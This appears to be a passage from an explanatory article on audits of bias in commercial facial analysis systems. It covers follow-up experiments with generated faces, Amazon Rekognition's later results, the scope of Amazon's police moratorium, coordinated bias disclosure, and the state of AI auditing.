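They suspected that differences in hair length contributed to the errors. Almost no light-skinned women in PPB have short hair, so a classifier that tends to treat short hair as a sign that someone is male will make more mistakes on the darker-skinned women, even if it ignores skin colour.

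To test this, the researchers needed faces that differed in one attribute at a time, which photographs of real people rarely do. They used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People rated 5,000 of its faces for attributes such as skin colour, hair length and apparent gender. From these ratings, the researchers worked out how to adjust the numbers so that one attribute changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

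The researchers then made eight versions of each of 1,000 faces, combining light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance. Five people rated each image for each attribute. The researchers used these ratings as the correct answers because a generated face has no real gender. After removing images of children, unconvincing faces and ambiguous ones, they had 5,335 images.

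On these faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on the two classifiers' errors. The classifiers had higher error rates for women with short hair than for women with longer hair, and age, makeup and facial hair also mattered. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the training data needed more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas an engineer looking at the PPB results might add more dark-skinned women.

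This is a serious challenge to a causal reading of the audit, but the experiment has weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The program had been trained mostly on Caucasian-looking faces, and it tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Earrings could help a classifier recognise the face as female, which would hide a real effect of skin colour. The experiment also changed skin tone while trying to keep the rest of the face the same, so it can't rule out that the classifiers were worse at reading facial features more common among African women. The researchers left out commercial systems, partly because companies can change them without notice, so the experiment doesn't show how Rekognition would have behaved.

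Even if hair length explained every error, the audit's error rates would still be correct. A woman whom the software labels male because her hair is short has still been mislabelled, and if darker-skinned women wear their hair short more often, more of them will be mislabelled. In August 2018, Microsoft's system made few errors on the same faces with the same hairstyles, so Amazon's errors were avoidable whatever their cause.

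The same approach produced a different result for facial recognition. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used generated faces to test three research models that match faces, and found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian groups. The method can evidently detect racial differences. The contrast is another reason not to assume that errors in gender classification and matching have the same cause.

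### A later test of Rekognition's gender labels

In October 2019, fourteen months after the audit, Rekognition's gender labels were much better. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups. The researchers included both Buolamwini and Raji, who had criticised Amazon.

| October 2019 | Gender accuracy | Gap between best and worst subgroup |
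|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.94% | 0.25 points |
| Amazon | 99.75% | 0.50 points |
| Clarifai | 85.97% | 19.10 points |

There were 20 photographs of each celebrity, so Amazon's figure works out to about four errors in 1,600 images, two of them on darker-skinned women. Rekognition also found nearly all the faces, at similar rates across subgroups. It estimated age much less evenly, with a gap of 29.10 points between the best and worst subgroups.

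The gender result supports Wood's claim that Rekognition had improved, but the fall from 31.37 points to 0.50 is not a clean before-and-after comparison. Each subgroup had only 20 people, and twenty photographs of the same person are not independent tests. These people were among the most photographed celebrities in the world, so their pictures may well have been in the companies' training data. Female stars may also be more likely than female members of parliament to have the long hair and makeup that help a classifier classify their gender correctly.

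Still, the photographs were hard enough that Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited before, did badly on them, with its worst results for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's near-perfect score also suggests that its improvement since 2017 did not come only from tuning to PPB.

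## What changed at Amazon and in AI auditing?

By October 2019 Amazon had mostly fixed Rekognition's gender labels, at least on photographs of celebrities, but it was still selling the service to police. On 10 June 2020 it announced a one-year halt to police use in a statement titled *We are implementing a one year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Groups such as Thorn, which look for trafficking victims and missing children, could keep using the software. Amazon said that Congress seemed ready to regulate facial recognition and that a year might give it enough time. Amazon did not mention accuracy, bias or any audit.

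### Why Amazon stopped

The stated reason doesn't explain the timing very well. Amazon said it had already been asking for regulation, and it had kept selling Rekognition in the meantime. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that the company did not say why it acted when it did.

George Floyd died on 25 May 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck, and by June people were protesting across the United States. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM was giving up general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon followed two days later. Microsoft said shortly afterwards that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law regulating it.

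The audit's results don't explain this sequence. Microsoft's system had performed far better than Amazon's in the August 2018 tests, yet both companies and IBM stepped back from selling facial recognition to police at about the same time.

The research probably had a slower effect, by giving campaigners something to cite. Shareholders who had asked Amazon to stop selling to police referred to *Gender Shades*. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* called Buolamwini and Raji's work instrumental in revealing bias, and attributed the halt to years of pressure from civil-society groups, investors and others. The ACLU (2020) pointed to its own two-year campaign. Without the audit, that campaign would still have had the ACLU's face-matching test on members of Congress. Vanian (2020) cited that test in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*.

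Vanian also quoted Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who called the halt a "public relations stunt" and expected Amazon to spend the year improving its algorithms and lobbying for weak rules. On 18 May 2021 Dastin (2021) reported for Reuters that Amazon was extending the halt "until further notice". The company gave no reason, and Congress had not passed the law Amazon had said it was waiting for. More than five years later, Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that lawmakers were reviving a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems.

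### What the halt covers

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition listed in a Justice Department inventory of AI systems, under an FBI project called Tyr. The FBI planned to customise the software to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The entry did not mention facial recognition. Rekognition can label a gun in a picture without analysing faces, so the entry doesn't show that the FBI was matching faces. The FBI declined to comment.

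Amazon replied that the halt applied to police departments using face comparison in criminal investigations, and that it had not relaxed the halt. The June 2020 announcement was broader. It covered "police use" of facial recognition and did not mention criminal investigations. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found the narrower wording from 26 June 2020 onwards. A copy from 24 June did not mention the halt. Amazon had therefore narrowed its promise within about two weeks of making it, long before anyone asked about the FBI. Computer Weekly also asked whether the halt applied to federal agencies, but the reply it printed did not answer this question.

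The current AWS terms are also unclear about police use of face comparison. The May 2026 version bars "police departments" from using it in criminal investigations, except to help find missing persons, but another clause sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that does so. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must also tell the public how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a warrant, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.

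These clauses are easiest to reconcile if some law enforcement agencies, perhaps including the FBI, do not count as police departments. This is an inference, because AWS defines law enforcement agencies there but not police departments. The clauses also set no confidence threshold, although Amazon had told its critics that police should use 99%.

The halt does not cover gender classification, the only feature that Raji and Buolamwini tested. This clause does not stop a police department from using Rekognition to label the faces in a video male or female.

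In a second dispute, former Amazon employee Charles Forrest accused the company of breaking its promise by selling Rekognition's facial recognition to UK police. Police had run it on millions of mugshots in the Police National Database, according to case documents cited in Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon denied any breach. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and it warned that some passages seemed to treat AWS and Rekognition as the same thing, though customers can buy other AWS services without Rekognition. The employment tribunal considering Forrest's dismissal was due to rule on 14 June 2024 but missed the date, and its ruling would not necessarily establish what software the police were using.

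In its first response to Forrest, Amazon mainly pointed out that a self-imposed moratorium is not a legal obligation. This is a weakness of the halt, because AWS can enforce its terms against a police department but is also free to change them.

The halt also applies only to Amazon's own software. In 2025, Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* described emails in which AWS staff promoted other companies' products to West Coast police agencies. One was a Veritone tool for searching video and tracking faces.

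### How the auditors told the companies

Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether a company fixes its product after being named in an audit. They thought the way auditors report their findings affects the company's response, and they based their approach to reporting on computer security.

A security researcher who finds a hole in a product usually tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes. The delay keeps attackers from learning about the hole before there is a fix, and the prospect of publication keeps the company from ignoring the report. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Raji and Buolamwini proposed a "Coordinated Bias Disclosure" along the same lines, with *Gender Shades* as the worked example:

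1. Buolamwini and Gebru documented the error rates in May 2017.
2. On 19 December 2017 they sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ the paper with the company names removed.
3. The companies had about seven weeks to respond.
4. On 9 February 2018 The New York Times covered the study, with a link to the version that named the companies. A video and a website went with the launch.
5. Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own.

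Delaying disclosure of an audit finding protects the public less than delaying disclosure of a security flaw, because nobody can break into a system by knowing that it mislabels darker-skinned women. The delay mainly gives the company a chance to check the finding and start on a fix.

Naming several companies at once was also deliberate. Each company knew its rivals had seen the same results, and it might lose business if it alone did nothing. Testing through the public API reduced the legal risk of using a product in ways its maker does not allow.

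Raji and Buolamwini later worked on a report about applying bug bounties, which are rewards a company pays to outsiders who find flaws, to algorithmic harms. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) published it. Twitter ran such a scheme in 2021, after users had noticed bias in how it cropped images. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts that Twitter released the code and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate harm.

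### Did naming them work?

All three companies named in the first audit cut their error gaps within seven months of receiving the paper. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, did much worse in August 2018. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit was much more effective at reducing disparities in the products it named than in the others.

That needs a comparison they could not make. The usual way to estimate such an effect is:

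effect of naming = (fall in error at named companies) − (fall in error at unnamed companies)

Raji and Buolamwini could measure how much the named companies had improved, but not the unnamed ones, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark in 2017. If Rekognition had mislabelled half of the darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved by about 19 percentage points without being named, slightly more than IBM's 17.7. If its error rate had already been 31%, it would not have improved at all. The August 2018 results are consistent with both possibilities, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could draw no conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

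Kairos is also an odd choice for a comparison group, since its chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the company knew about the problem and still did badly. Perhaps being named in an audit pushes a company to act more than knowing about the problem does, or perhaps Kairos, as a small company, needed longer to collect new data.

It is also unclear whether public naming or the private notice led to the changes. Counted from 19 December, IBM's 66 days end on 23 February 2018, two weeks after the Times article. Two weeks is very little time to build and release a new commercial model, so IBM had probably started before it was publicly named. It may have hurried because publication was coming, but that would be an effect of the whole procedure, including the deadline, and not of publicity alone.

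The evidence is even less clear for Amazon, which updated Rekognition in November 2018, two months before Raji and Buolamwini published their audit. The good gender classification results of October 2019 could have come from that update or a later one, so they can't show that being named in the audit led Amazon to improve.

Comparing tasks within the same company gives somewhat better evidence. In the October 2019 test by Raji and colleagues, Microsoft and Amazon both had tiny gaps on gender and gaps of about 29 points on age. Auditors had previously named both companies for their gender gaps, but not for age. Clarifai, new to public auditing, did badly on gender. This is roughly what one would expect if companies fix what auditors measure and leave the rest. But age is harder to judge from a face than gender, and Clarifai's age gap was only 11.21 points, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

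*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed people who work in AI auditing, and 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI without public pressure. Their opinion is informed, but many of them were advocates and researchers with some stake in the answer.

### The auditors' doubts about audits

If companies fix what auditors measure, auditors need to choose carefully what to measure. Raji and colleagues included a narrow choice of target among five ethical concerns about audits like their own. They argued that even accurate gender classification can do harm, because it reinforces stereotypes and excludes non-binary people. An audit of gender classification errors may therefore lead a company to improve a feature that it ought to reconsider.

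Testing a product's answers also doesn't show how the company built it. Raji and colleagues looked at the lists of famous people behind the companies' celebrity-recognition features. About 75% of the celebrities they could classify on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% on a Microsoft list. Accuracy scores on 80 preselected celebrities would not have revealed this difference. Amazon did not publish its list.

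Privacy is the most awkward problem for the *Gender Shades* project, because the obvious remedy for a dataset with too few dark-skinned faces is to collect more pictures of real people. IBM responded to the first audit by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to join a facial recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues included their own audit in this criticism. They hadn't asked their 80 celebrities for consent either, and because their source had fewer pictures of Black people, each of those pictures was twice as likely to end up in the test.

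Their fourth concern was with how audits group people. To calculate error rates by group, an auditor has to assign every person to a category, and groups balanced by skin type and gender can still differ in other ways. In the celebrity set, the lighter-skinned women were 32 on average and the darker-skinned men 41, so a difference in error rates between those groups might be partly due to age.

Publishing a test set lets others check an audit, but it also lets companies train on the test data. Naming a company can also lead it to withdraw its product from public access. IBM removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. This keeps developers away from flawed software, but it also keeps auditors away, possibly while large customers continue to use it. Anyone who credits naming with the improvements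 should also hold it responsible for this loss of outside scrutiny.

Several US bills would have made a good audit result a condition for approving facial recognition or lifting a ban on it. Raji and colleagues opposed this because they believed that a good result cannot justify a deployment, although a bad one can justify stopping it.

### Who may audit, and on whose terms?

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, which Raji and Buolamwini wrote with Sasha Costanza-Chock, examined the wider field of AI auditing. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. Only 56 of those surveyed had taken part in an audit, and 11 of them were third-party auditors, who had no contract with the company they tested.

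The survey showed a field without rules. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework. Of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link to their process, four could point to published results. The others often couldn't because client contracts forbade publication. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the audited company never made. Respondents who named the best auditors tended to pick people who publish. Six named Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, though that result may be biased given who ran the survey.

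Uninvited auditors had particular trouble. About half of them lacked the data or technical access they needed, though the sample was only 11 people. One journalist described the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, as a constant threat, because collecting data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but the journalist said courts were divided.

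The paper recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, with key findings open to peer review. It also recommended that companies tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and that auditors consider real-world harm and involve the people most likely to suffer it. Its last recommendation was to evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them, although respondents had put accreditation among their lowest priorities.

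Some laws now require audits. New York City's rules for hiring software took effect in 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms undergo independent audits every year at their own expense. Unlike an auditor whom the company selects and pays, Raji and Buolamwini needed nobody's permission. Drawing on the history of corporate-responsibility audits, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned that letting companies select and pay their auditors compromises the auditors and lets companies hide findings behind non-disclosure agreements. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) called audits by researchers and civil society vital and argued that Europe needs to include them in a system that goes beyond its AI Act.

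*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) returned to the computer-security model and applied it to general-purpose AI. It proposed standard reports for flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith testers from legal action, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers auditors who are given access by companies. It would require them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. It accepts that the public may see only a summary or a redacted version, while boards and sometimes regulators get the full report.
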